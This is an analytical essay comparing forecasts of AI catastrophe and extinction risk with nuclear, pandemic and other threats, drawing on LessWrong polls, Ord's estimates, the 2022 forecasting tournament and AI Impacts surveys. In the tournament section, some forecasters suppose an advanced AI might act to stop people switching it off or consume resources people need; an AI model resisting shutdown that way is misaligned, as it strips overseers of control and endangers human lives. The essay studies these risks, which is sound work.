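The common claim that unfriendly AI will become the main danger in about fifty years has no clear origin. In an early remark that comes close, a commenter on the 2011 LessWrong results supposed that building a friendly AI might take 50 years, and argued that people should meanwhile work directly on dangers that could strike within 10 or 20. That hypothetical figure was for how long it would take to build a safe AI, not for when an unsafe one would become the leading risk.

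The claim may be a rounded version of the timelines common in those years. The median arrival date was 58 years away in the 2009 poll and 69 years away in the 2011 poll, where the earliest quarter of answers fell within 39 years. If people took the figure from such medians, they confused the median arrival date with the crossover date.

The 2011 answers can still yield an estimate close to fifty years. If one person's timeline matched the spread of the answers, it would give a 25% chance of arrival by 2050, 50% by 2080 and 75% by 2150, with the probability assumed to be spread evenly between those dates. This is crude, since the answers came from many people who disagreed. With the conditional risk of 5% and the rival risk of 1 in 30 per century from the earlier worked example, AI's cumulative risk would overtake the rival risk in about 2056, some 45 years after the survey. With a conditional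 risk of 10%, it would do so well before 2050. Fifty years was therefore a defensible estimate in 2011 for someone who thought advanced AI only moderately dangerous, but much too long for someone who thought it very dangerous.

The fifty-year estimate does not fit the 2023 answers well. A quarter of the 2023 respondents who gave a date put the singularity at 2033 or earlier. If a singularity carries a 5% risk, that implies a 1.25% risk from AI in the first ten years, compared with 0.33% from the competing risk. Anyone who shares the 2023 respondents' timeline and still says "fifty years" must think that advanced AI would be very safe, or that its dangers would take decades to appear.

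### Do communities name the threat they work on?

In 2013, a LessWrong user argued that groups tend to see the greatest danger in whatever they already care about. Environmentalists would name global warming or pollution, left-wing bloggers would name inequality, Catholic bishops would name abortion or sexual immorality, and LessWrong's many programmers would name unfriendly AI. The user advised treating all such claims about the greatest danger with caution, but had not polled these groups.

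If this is right, a high ranking for AI on LessWrong would be poor evidence that AI is dangerous. Several people objected that the groups were answering different questions. For example, a bishop who calls sexual immorality the greatest threat to society is not estimating the chance that it will kill 90% of humanity. One commenter thought that most of the apparent disagreement would disappear if everyone specified who would suffer and how badly.

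Others replied that only 13.5% of respondents to the 2012 survey had picked AI. The original user answered that this was still high compared with other communities, and that only about a third of LessWrong's readers were programmers or computer scientists. The theory required only that such people be the most likely to pick AI. Another reader then found that, among respondents who worked in computing, including AI, 14.4% had picked AI and 23.7% an engineered pandemic. These figures are almost the same as those for the whole survey, and imply that about 13% of everyone else picked AI. The difference between the two groups is small enough to be chance.

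This is good evidence against the idea that programmers on LessWrong favour AI because it is their own field. It is much weaker evidence on whether LessWrong as a whole favours AI, because the programmers and biologists there had been reading the same essays. Answering that second question requires comparing LessWrong with another community.

One commenter cited a poll from an astronomy forum about the greatest danger of the 21st century. Nuclear war came first with 19.8%, followed by resource depletion with 10%. Another 9.4% said there was no threat, 8.4% chose an asteroid strike and 4.5% chose AI. The commenter presented this as a counterexample, since one might have expected astronomers to put asteroids first.

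But the numbers seem to support a weaker version of the theory, in which each group gives its own subject extra weight without putting it first. Members of the astronomy forum chose asteroids about twice as often as LessWrong's readers did in 2012 (8.4% against 3.6%), and LessWrong's readers chose AI three times as often as the forum's members (13.5% against 4.5%). The comparison is rough because the astronomy poll offered more options and did not require the danger to kill 90% of humanity. The commenter also did not say how many people voted.

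Even a real difference between the groups wouldn't show whether people joined a group because they were worried or became worried after joining. Some commenters thought that people become environmentalists because they fear global warming. Another had known people who became environmentalists for social reasons and learned to fear global warming afterwards. This matters because a group's opinion deserves more weight if its members were independently convinced by good arguments than if they copied each other.

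The best evidence on this point from LessWrong is an analysis that a reader posted under *2011 Survey Results*. It covered the 822 respondents who had answered at least one probability question in the right format. The reader combined how long each respondent had been in the community, how much of Yudkowsky's main series of essays they had read, and their karma (a score based on other users' votes) into a single measure of ties to the community, then compared it with their answers to the other questions.

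People with stronger ties to the community expected the singularity sooner and were more likely to give a date at all. They also gave humanity a lower chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe and more often picked unfriendly AI as the most likely disaster. Each of these links would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, and all of them remained when the reader left out time in the community. The reader did not report how large the links were. There was no link with age or gender, so the pattern doesn't seem to come from older members or from men.

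These results are consistent with the community influencing its members' rankings, but also with other explanations. Yudkowsky's essays may have persuaded people with good arguments. People who already feared AI may have stayed longer and read more, while others lost interest. Since each person answered only once, the survey can't show whether anybody changed their mind. A survey that followed the same people from the week they joined would distinguish these explanations much better.

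Members with stronger ties to the community were more likely to have signed up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, or to be considering it. Yet they gave it a lower chance of working than newcomers did. This counts against simple conformity, at least on this subject, because cryonics is a popular idea in the community.

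## Expert estimates that compare AI with pandemics, nuclear war and other threats

Readers could pick only one disaster in the LessWrong surveys. A few specialists and forecasters have put a probability on each threat, which shows how far AI is ahead of or behind the others. Two exercises, a conference survey in 2008 and a forecasting tournament in 2022, covered more than one level of severity. In both, AI ranked higher as a cause of extinction than as a cause of mass death.

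### The 2008 Oxford conference survey

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers to an informal survey of participants, mostly academics, at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. Respondents gave their best guess at the chance of several types of disaster before 2100, at three levels of severity.

| Cause of death before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
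|---|---|---|---|
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

AI came seventh of the eight causes for a million deaths and joint fifth for a billion, but joint first for extinction. It rose because its median was 5% for both a billion deaths and extinction. Respondents seem to have thought that a machine able and willing to kill a billion people would go on to kill the rest. By the same rough comparison, they gave humanity a nine in ten chance of surviving nuclear wars that killed a billion people, and a 99 in 100 chance of surviving a natural pandemic that did.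 (The comparison is rough because the median respondent for one severity may not be the median respondent for another.)

The survey's wording slightly lowered pandemics relative to AI, because it counted everyone killed by superintelligent AI but only those killed by the single biggest pandemic. Three pandemics that killed 400 million people each would not have counted as a billion deaths. This difference can't explain AI's position in the last column, which covers human extinction, because extinction can happen only once.

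Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating the results with caution. They did not report the number of respondents and left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. If people tended to leave the stranger threats blank, excluding those answers would have raised the medians for AI and nanotechnology most. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes probably worry about them more than other academics do.

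The nanotechnology results are a reason to be cautious about all such rankings. In 2008, these specialists thought nanotechnology weapons were as likely as AI to end humanity. By 2016, only 1% of the LessWrong respondents who picked a disaster chose nanotechnology. Nobody had made such weapons safe in the meantime, but people seem to have stopped expecting them soon. A similar change in expectations could move AI down a ranking too.

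### Toby Ord's estimates and later revisions

Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* gives his own estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe over the following century. Hadshar's comparison, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists them as 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. Ord put the total risk from all causes at 1 in 6, so AI made up about three fifths of it.

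The estimated risk from AI is a hundred times that from nuclear war, so one of the two estimates would have to be wrong by that factor to change their order. It is only three times the estimated risk from engineered pandemics, which is a small difference for estimates of this kind. The estimates cover the whole century, so they are compatible with AI being the largest risk from the first year or only from the fortieth.

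These numbers are the forecasts of one person, who knows less about each threat than its specialists do, as the economist Ezra Karger pointed out in Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Many people nevertheless cite them as though they were a consensus. *Exaggerating the risks (part 13)* argues that even the estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics needs a solid argument, and doubts that anyone would expect 10,000 repeats of Covid-19 to include a single existential catastrophe. Lowering that estimate would leave AI in first place, but the larger estimates need a solid argument at least as much.

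In the 2024 lecture, Ord explained why the climate risk had fallen and the nuclear risk had risen. Most of the existential risk from climate change came from the worst cases, which now look less likely. Emissions are well below the highest pathway that climate scientists model, and the likely range of warming if carbon dioxide doubles has narrowed from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Nuclear risk rose after Russia invaded Ukraine. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was also due to expire, and a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the money for work on nuclear peace had pulled out. Ord had rated the risk from nuclear war low partly because scientists know of no way today's arsenals could cause extinction, and much larger arsenals could weaken that argument.

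Ord's account of pandemic risk is mixed. Covid-19 exposed weak institutions, and governments spent little on preparing for the next pandemic. But scientists produced several vaccines within a year, when the expert consensus had been that it would take at least two. Better air filtration and genetic sequencing of waste water could help against almost any disease. Language models, however, may help more people make dangerous pathogens.

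The kind of danger AI posed had changed. When Ord wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents that had no information about human values. Language models are trained on a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong, and they are not agents unless someone makes them so, so the scenario in the book no longer applied directly. Companies have since turned them into agents on a large scale, which makes this less reassuring than it was in 2024. Ord also thought competition had become more dangerous, because some of the world's largest companies had joined a race that used to involve a few laboratories. None of these changes clearly alters how the original estimates ranked the risks.

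### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock wanted to know whether other people would give estimates like Ord's, but found no systematic survey covering all the main threats. With colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, they ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people whose forecasts had been unusually accurate on questions that resolve within a year or two. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general.

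The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. Next, the organisers merged these into mixed teams, which debated and revised again. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could update once more. Participants also wrote down their reasons, and the organisers gave prizes for the best ones.

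Good forecasts about 2100 are hard to reward, and forecasts about extinction are even harder, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and earned more the closer they got. This gives people a reason to think carefully, but it rewards knowing other people's opinions, which may be wrong. The superforecasters scored better than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

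All participants estimated the chance of a catastrophe and the chance of extinction. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of the people alive would die within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says that probably no event in recorded history would count as a catastrophe by this definition, since the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of humanity but took decades.

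### Forecasts of catastrophe

The table gives each group's median at the end of the tournament. The nuclear experts' figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and the biorisk experts' from Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

| Cause of a catastrophe | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
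| AI | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| Nuclear weapons | Experts in other fields | 1.4% | 4% | 8% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | – | – | 0.8% |
| Engineered pathogens | Biorisk experts | – | – | 3% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | – | – | 1% |
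| Natural pathogens | Biorisk experts | – | – | 0.85% |
| Other natural causes, such as asteroids | Superforecasters | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% |

The organisers kept questions about the worst pandemics out of the main tournament because they feared that debating how to cause one would spread dangerous ideas. Participants answered those questions in separate surveys before and after the tournament, and only for 2100. Just seven biorisk experts completed the final survey.

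The superforecasters do not expect AI to become the leading cause of catastrophe this century. They consider nuclear weapons fifty times as likely as AI to cause one by 2030, two and a half times as likely by 2050 and almost twice as likely by 2100. Between 2050 and 2100, their estimate rises by 2.2 percentage points for nuclear weapons and 1.4 for AI, so nuclear weapons seem to lead even in the second half of the century alone. The superforecasters do rank AI above both kinds of pandemic by 2100.

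The AI experts probably expected AI to overtake nuclear weapons, but the published tables don't list their nuclear forecasts separately. The closest substitute is the nuclear forecast from experts in other fields, a group that probably includes most of the AI experts. Using that substitute, AI is a quarter as likely as nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe by 2030, slightly more likely by 2050 and 1.5 times as likely by 2100. AI overtakes nuclear weapons at some point in the 2040s, depending on how one fills in the years between.

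### Forecasts of extinction

The same people gave a different order when the question was extinction.

| Cause of extinction | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
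| Nuclear weapons | Experts in other fields | 0.01% | 0.071% | 0.19% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | – | – | 0.01% |
| Engineered pathogens | Biorisk experts | – | – | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | – | – | 0.0018% |
| Natural pathogens | Biorisk experts | – | – | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes, such as asteroids | Superforecasters | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |

The superforecasters thought AI was less likely to end humanity by 2030 than asteroids and other natural causes, and a tenth as likely to do so as nuclear weapons. They thought AI was three times as likely as nuclear weapons to end humanity by 2050, and five times as likely by 2100. Their estimate for AI by 2050 must also be higher than their estimate for pandemics by that date, because it exceeds their estimate for pandemics over the whole century.

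The crossover therefore falls between 2030 and 2050, but forecasts for only three dates can't narrow it further. AI passes nuclear weapons in 2031 if both risks grow by a constant number of percentage points a year, or in 2044 if both grow by a constant proportion. Both years are well before 2060, the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI. In the earlier worked example, AI also became the leading risk long before it was likely to have arrived.

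When the AI experts' estimates are again compared with those of experts in other fields, AI already leads as an extinction risk by 2030, at 0.02% against 0.01%. So the same experts would rank AI first for extinction about a decade earlier than for catastrophe.

The participants' written reasons help explain why severity matters so much. Many thought a nuclear war could kill a tenth of humanity if it struck many cities or caused a severe nuclear winter, though they disagreed a lot about whether nuclear winter would happen. But such a war would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and people on remote islands or in the Arctic would probably survive. Forecasters who were less worried about AI argued that it would have little reason to go to the effort of hunting down remote communities. The more worried ones replied that it might try to stop anyone from switching it off, or might use up resources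 that people need to live.

Dividing the extinction figure by the catastrophe figure for 2100 gives a rough idea of how often each group thought a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone. The superforecasters' ratio is 18% for AI, 2% for nuclear weapons and about 1% for engineered pathogens. The 2008 conference's ratio for AI was 100%, if a catastrophe is defined as a billion deaths. The superforecasters must have given much more weight than the conference did to cases in which AI kills many people but not nearly everyone, perhaps because terrorists used it to design a weapon or because people fought back and won.

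The superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, but their estimates for the causes in the table add up to only 0.47%. Medians need not add up, and the forecasters estimated the total separately. Taken at face value, though, the figures imply that the leading threat is missing from the table.

### Comparing figures from different groups

Taking each threat's estimate from the people who know most about it, such as AI experts for AI and nuclear experts for nuclear weapons, can make the ranking depend more on the choice of people than on the threats. For catastrophe by 2050, the AI experts' figure for AI is 2.7 times the superforecasters' figure for nuclear weapons, which would put AI ahead. Nuclear weapons would rank above AI if the comparison instead used the nuclear experts' figure for nuclear weapons, which is 4.7 times the superforecasters' figure for AI.

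Experts gave higher risks than superforecasters for most threats, but the gap varied. For catastrophe by 2100, the experts' estimate was twice the superforecasters' for nuclear weapons and almost six times theirs for AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, people who gave high estimates for one threat also tended to give high estimates for the others. A high estimate for AI may therefore partly reflect a general belief that the world is fragile.

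Even published summaries have this problem. Williams reports that every category of participant, including the specialists in each field, considered biological risk the smallest of the three human-made threats. But the biorisk experts gave engineered pathogens a 1% chance of causing extinction, which is higher than the nuclear experts' 0.55% for nuclear weapons. The superforecasters' estimates don't have this problem, because the same group estimated every risk. The superforecasters and Ord both ranked AI first, but the superforecasters put nuclear weapons about seven times above engineered pathogens as a cause of extinction, while Ord put engineered pandemics over thirty times above nuclear war as a cause of existential catastrophe.

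### Four months without agreement

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and payments for persuasive arguments. The organisers had hoped that argument would bring the groups together. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried the others were. The 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, described earlier, followed up on this disagreement.

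Some participants blamed the format. They debated in written comments, and one recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time the details had been forgotten. Another, the superforecaster Peter McCluskey, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts and thought there were too many questions to discuss any of them properly.

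The experts were also an unusual sample. According to comments on the institute's announcement, 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and 42% had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9%. Many effective altruists consider AI a top priority, so the experts' high figures may partly reflect who agreed to take part. But the experts' links to the movement make their nuclear forecasts more surprising, since people in it usually rate extinction from nuclear war as very unlikely.

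The smallest estimates are the least reliable. In a parallel survey of the public, people gave chances of extinction about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect on the tournament's participants, because experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even a tenfold effect would matter for the extinction ranking in 2030, where AI and nuclear weapons differ by 0.0009 of a percentage point. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions* also reports that between five and ten participants per question, most of them superforecasters, put the chance of extinction at exactly zero.

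Hadshar reports that, after the tournament, both groups said they would give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second when asked how they would spend $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on preventing catastrophes. They may have thought that nuclear war was the larger problem but that AI was more neglected.

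### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups badly underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

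| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Forecasts of AI spending also proved too low. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million. Astral Codex Ten cites a leak that put the cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at $63 million.

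Neither group was too cautious about technology in general, though. Both expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was ($4.50 a kilogram for the superforecasters and $3.50 for the experts, against an actual $7.50). Both also overestimated, by a factor of at least thirty, the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would be removing from the air, and the experts were further off than the superforecasters.

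Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts greatly improved accuracy, which is some reason to prefer the group medians in the tables above to any single person's list, including Ord's.

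Forecasters' accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-run risk from AI, nuclear weapons or pandemics, so we can't use the resolved questions to decide which group to believe about 2100. The results do suggest that the superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would develop, and correcting their timelines would raise their estimates of AI risk.

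In the organisers' final survey, the superforecasters who responded gave a median estimate of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. When they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070, their estimate rose to 1%. The AI experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%. The assumption therefore raised the superforecasters' estimate more than fourfold, but it was still lower than the experts' estimate without the assumption. As in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, most of the difference between the groups must come from what they expect such AI to do once it exists.

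It's less clear whether faster timelines would put AI ahead of nuclear weapons as a cause of catastrophe, because the survey had no question about it. Astral Codex Ten made a rough calculation using Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts. The Metaculus estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% in July 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. If the superforecasters had raised their estimate in proportion, it would be about 5%, just above their 4% for nuclear weapons. But when the institute asked a few participants again in May 2023, most kept their old forecasts.

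The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Pandemics that AI helps to cause

More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute studied a risk that falls under two of the tournament's categories. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, it asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that this estimate rose to 1.5% if language models reached certain levels of ability.

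On those assumptions, four fifths of the risk would be due to AI. The threshold of 100,000 deaths is thousands of times lower than the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, so the figures can't be added to the tables above. But if a similar proportion held for much larger epidemics, whether AI ranks above engineered pathogens could easily depend on whether a survey counts those deaths under AI or under pathogens.

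### Lists of published estimates

Researchers have also collected estimates from many sources into databases and tables, which are convenient but easy to misuse. The AI estimates in Hadshar's comparison range from 0.0005% to Ord's 10%, a factor of 20,000. The estimates for biological threats in Williams's list range from 0.01% to 3.3%. The outcomes being estimated range from the death of 95% of people to a permanent loss of human potential, and the deadlines range from 2070 to 2120.

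Choosing one entry from each list could produce almost any ranking. For example, Ord's 3.3% for engineered pandemics is higher than Metaculus's 1.9% for extinction from AI. Comparing estimates within each source gives a much more consistent ranking. The 2008 conference, Ord, Metaculus and the superforecasters all appear in both lists, and all four put AI above biological threats, by factors of about two to thirty. They may have influenced one another, since people who make such forecasts tend to read the same books, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent judgements would be.

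### The World Economic Forum's rankings

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, the most widely reported ranking of global threats, does not specifically measure risk to human life. It ranks "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th over the next two years and fifth over the next ten, up from sixth in the 2025 report's ten-year ranking. Extreme weather ranks first over ten years, followed by biodiversity loss, changes to the Earth's natural systems, and misinformation. AI rises more places between the two-year and ten-year lists than any of the other 32 risks.

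For these lists, the World Economic Forum asked over 1,300 people to rate the likely impact of each risk from 1 to 7. It calls the average rating "severity". Respondents don't estimate a probability or a number of deaths, and they may be thinking of economic or political damage. A risk that is almost certain to do moderate harm can therefore outrank one with a small chance of killing everybody. AI's fifth place means that respondents expect it to do a lot of damage within ten years, but the ranking is very weak evidence of whether they think AI could cause a global catastrophe.

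The two-year ranking is also hard to interpret. The Forum suggests that respondents may see harm from AI as distant, or may count it under risks already on the list, such as armed conflict and misinformation. In a separate question, respondents chose the single biggest risk of 2026, and AI came eighth, with 4% of the votes. A risk can rank much higher on that question than on average severity if a small minority is very worried about it.

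Over ten years, AI ranks well above biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, which reach the top ten only among respondents under 30. The superforecasters' estimates for 2030 instead put nuclear weapons far ahead of AI. Some of the difference may be because AI improved much faster between 2022 and 2026 than the superforecasters had expected. But nuclear war is also unlikely in any given decade, though it would kill a huge number of people, and such threats almost inevitably rank low when respondents are asked about likely impact.

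## Expert estimates of when advanced AI will arrive, and how they have held up

Most surveys of AI specialists ask when machines will match people, and often how likely the result is to be disastrous. They don't ask about other threats, so their answers alone can't show how AI ranks against them. The forecast dates have changed a lot, once by more than a decade in little over a year, while the median estimates of the chance of disaster have barely changed.

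### Early interviews and polls

In 2011 and 2012 the blogger Alexander Kruel emailed questions to 37 people who worked on AI or related subjects. Among those who gave full numerical answers, the median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI were 2025, 2035 and 2070. Most of them seemed to find it implausible that such AI would cause human extinction.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person by 2040–2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents expected machines far more capable than people within another 30 years, and put the chance that this would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" at about one in three. That figure is not comparable with an estimate of extinction risk, because "bad"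 includes outcomes well short of catastrophe.

### How AI Impacts surveys researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran much larger surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, the organisers listed researchers who had published the year before at six leading AI conferences and journals, and found email addresses for 92% of them. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), they first tested the survey on two random groups of about 1,000 people, offering money to only one group, and then decided to pay everyone $50. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. The 2016 and 2022 rounds drew on two conferences and had 352 and 738 respondents.

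The main question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to judge feasibility, not adoption, and assume no major disruption to science. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called this "a very high bar" because it covers physical tasks as well as intellectual ones. An AI that could defeat every human strategist but not install a kitchen would fall short of HLMI and might still be dangerous. AI may therefore become the leading risk before HLMI arrives.

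*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes two formats for asking when HLMI will exist. Half of the respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The others gave the chance that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Both formats produce three points on the same probability curve, so their results should match. But the 50% point was 17 years away when respondents chose the years and 34 years away when the organisers did. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, and the organisers gave them equal weight.

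To combine the answers, they fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each respondent's three points and averaged the curves. The published 50% date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, which is not quite the same as the median respondent's 50% date. The difference matters most for early dates. Suppose nine people think HLMI is impossible before 2100 and a tenth is certain that it will exist by 2027. The average curve then shows a 10% chance by 2027, although nobody gave that answer. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting and averaging the curves both require judgement, so other analysts could get different dates from the same answers.

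### Tasks and occupations

In 2023 the average forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The organisers asked a separate random group about the full automation of labour, defined as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. This group's forecast was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

It is hard to see how both forecasts could be right, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The organisers assigned people to the questions at random, so the 69-year gap must come mainly from the questions rather than from who answered them. Grace and colleagues think the gap is a framing effect to the extent that the two questions describe the same event. They also found gaps of more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

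The researchers don't know why people asked about occupations gave later dates than people asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The occupations group first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest cases may have led them to give later dates. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without disruption. Some respondents may also have thought of occupations as involving more physical work, or have estimated when employers would actually replace their staff, despite being told not to.

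Asking about occupations instead of HLMI moves the median forecast 69 years later, but in the earlier worked example it delays the date when AI overtakes the rival risk by little more than a decade, because that date depends on the early part of the curve. The example assumes a conditional risk of 5% for AI and a rival risk of 1 in 30 per century. On the HLMI curve, AI's cumulative risk reaches 0.5% by 2027, when the rival has accumulated 0.13% since the survey. On the occupations curve, AI's risk reaches 0.5% by 2037, when the rival has accumulated 0.47%.

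### The chance of disaster

Every respondent in 2023 had to assume that HLMI would exist one day and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each also saw one of three questions about extinction.

| Question | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 5% | 5% | 9% |
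| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 10% | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same as the second question, within 100 years | not asked | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way it could cause extinction, so the third figure should not exceed the second. It did in both years, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. As in the YouGov poll of 2023, naming a specific cause seems to have made the disaster feel more likely. Adding the 100-year limit did not change the median. Respondents may think nearly all the danger falls within a century, or may not have adjusted their answers to the deadline.

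Only the first question gives a conditional risk. Its median answer was 5%, which happens to match the illustrative figure in the worked example. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the same median for 2016. Respondents disagreed widely. In 2023, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, and one in ten put it at 25% or more. About two thirds thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

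The 5% figure also covers outcomes other than death. AI Impacts acknowledges in its *FAQ* that nobody can tell how much of the figure is for literal extinction, and that some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments. The figure therefore fits a ranking of existential catastrophes better than a ranking of threats to human life.

The danger could begin before or after HLMI. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty. Someone who thinks only vastly superior machines could overpower humanity would therefore expect that danger some years after the survey's dates for HLMI. Misuse could come much earlier, because dangerous groups would not need HLMI to make tools such as engineered viruses with AI. Asked about the next thirty years, 73% of respondents thought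 this kind of misuse deserved substantial or extreme concern.

### Is the 5% an artefact of who answered?

Newspapers reported that the 2023 survey found researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the survey might have been biased towards alarm. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) gave the most common reason for doubt, which is that many AI researchers don't seem very worried about AI and may never have opened the survey.

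AI Impacts replied that 15% is an ordinary response rate. One review found a median of 26% across 199 surveys, but expected only about 10% when organisers invite more than 20,000 people. A similar survey of AI researchers got 4%. These comparisons show that the survey is no worse than others of its kind, but they don't show that it is unbiased.

The rest of the reply is stronger. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished it, so the extinction questions did not drive many away. Only about 10% of respondents were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many could have been people who work on AI risk. AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject, and their median estimate of the chance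 of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%.

That last result rules out the idea that a committed minority produced the headline figure. But if people who can hardly remember thinking about a question give the same answer as everyone else, 5% may partly be what people write when they mean "unlikely, but I can't dismiss it".

The known differences between respondents and non-respondents would not all bias the results in the same direction. Women were about a third less likely than average to take part and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to take part, but they expected HLMI sooner and gave higher estimates of risk. Authors with more than 1,000 citations also responded less often. Of those who did respond, 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents.

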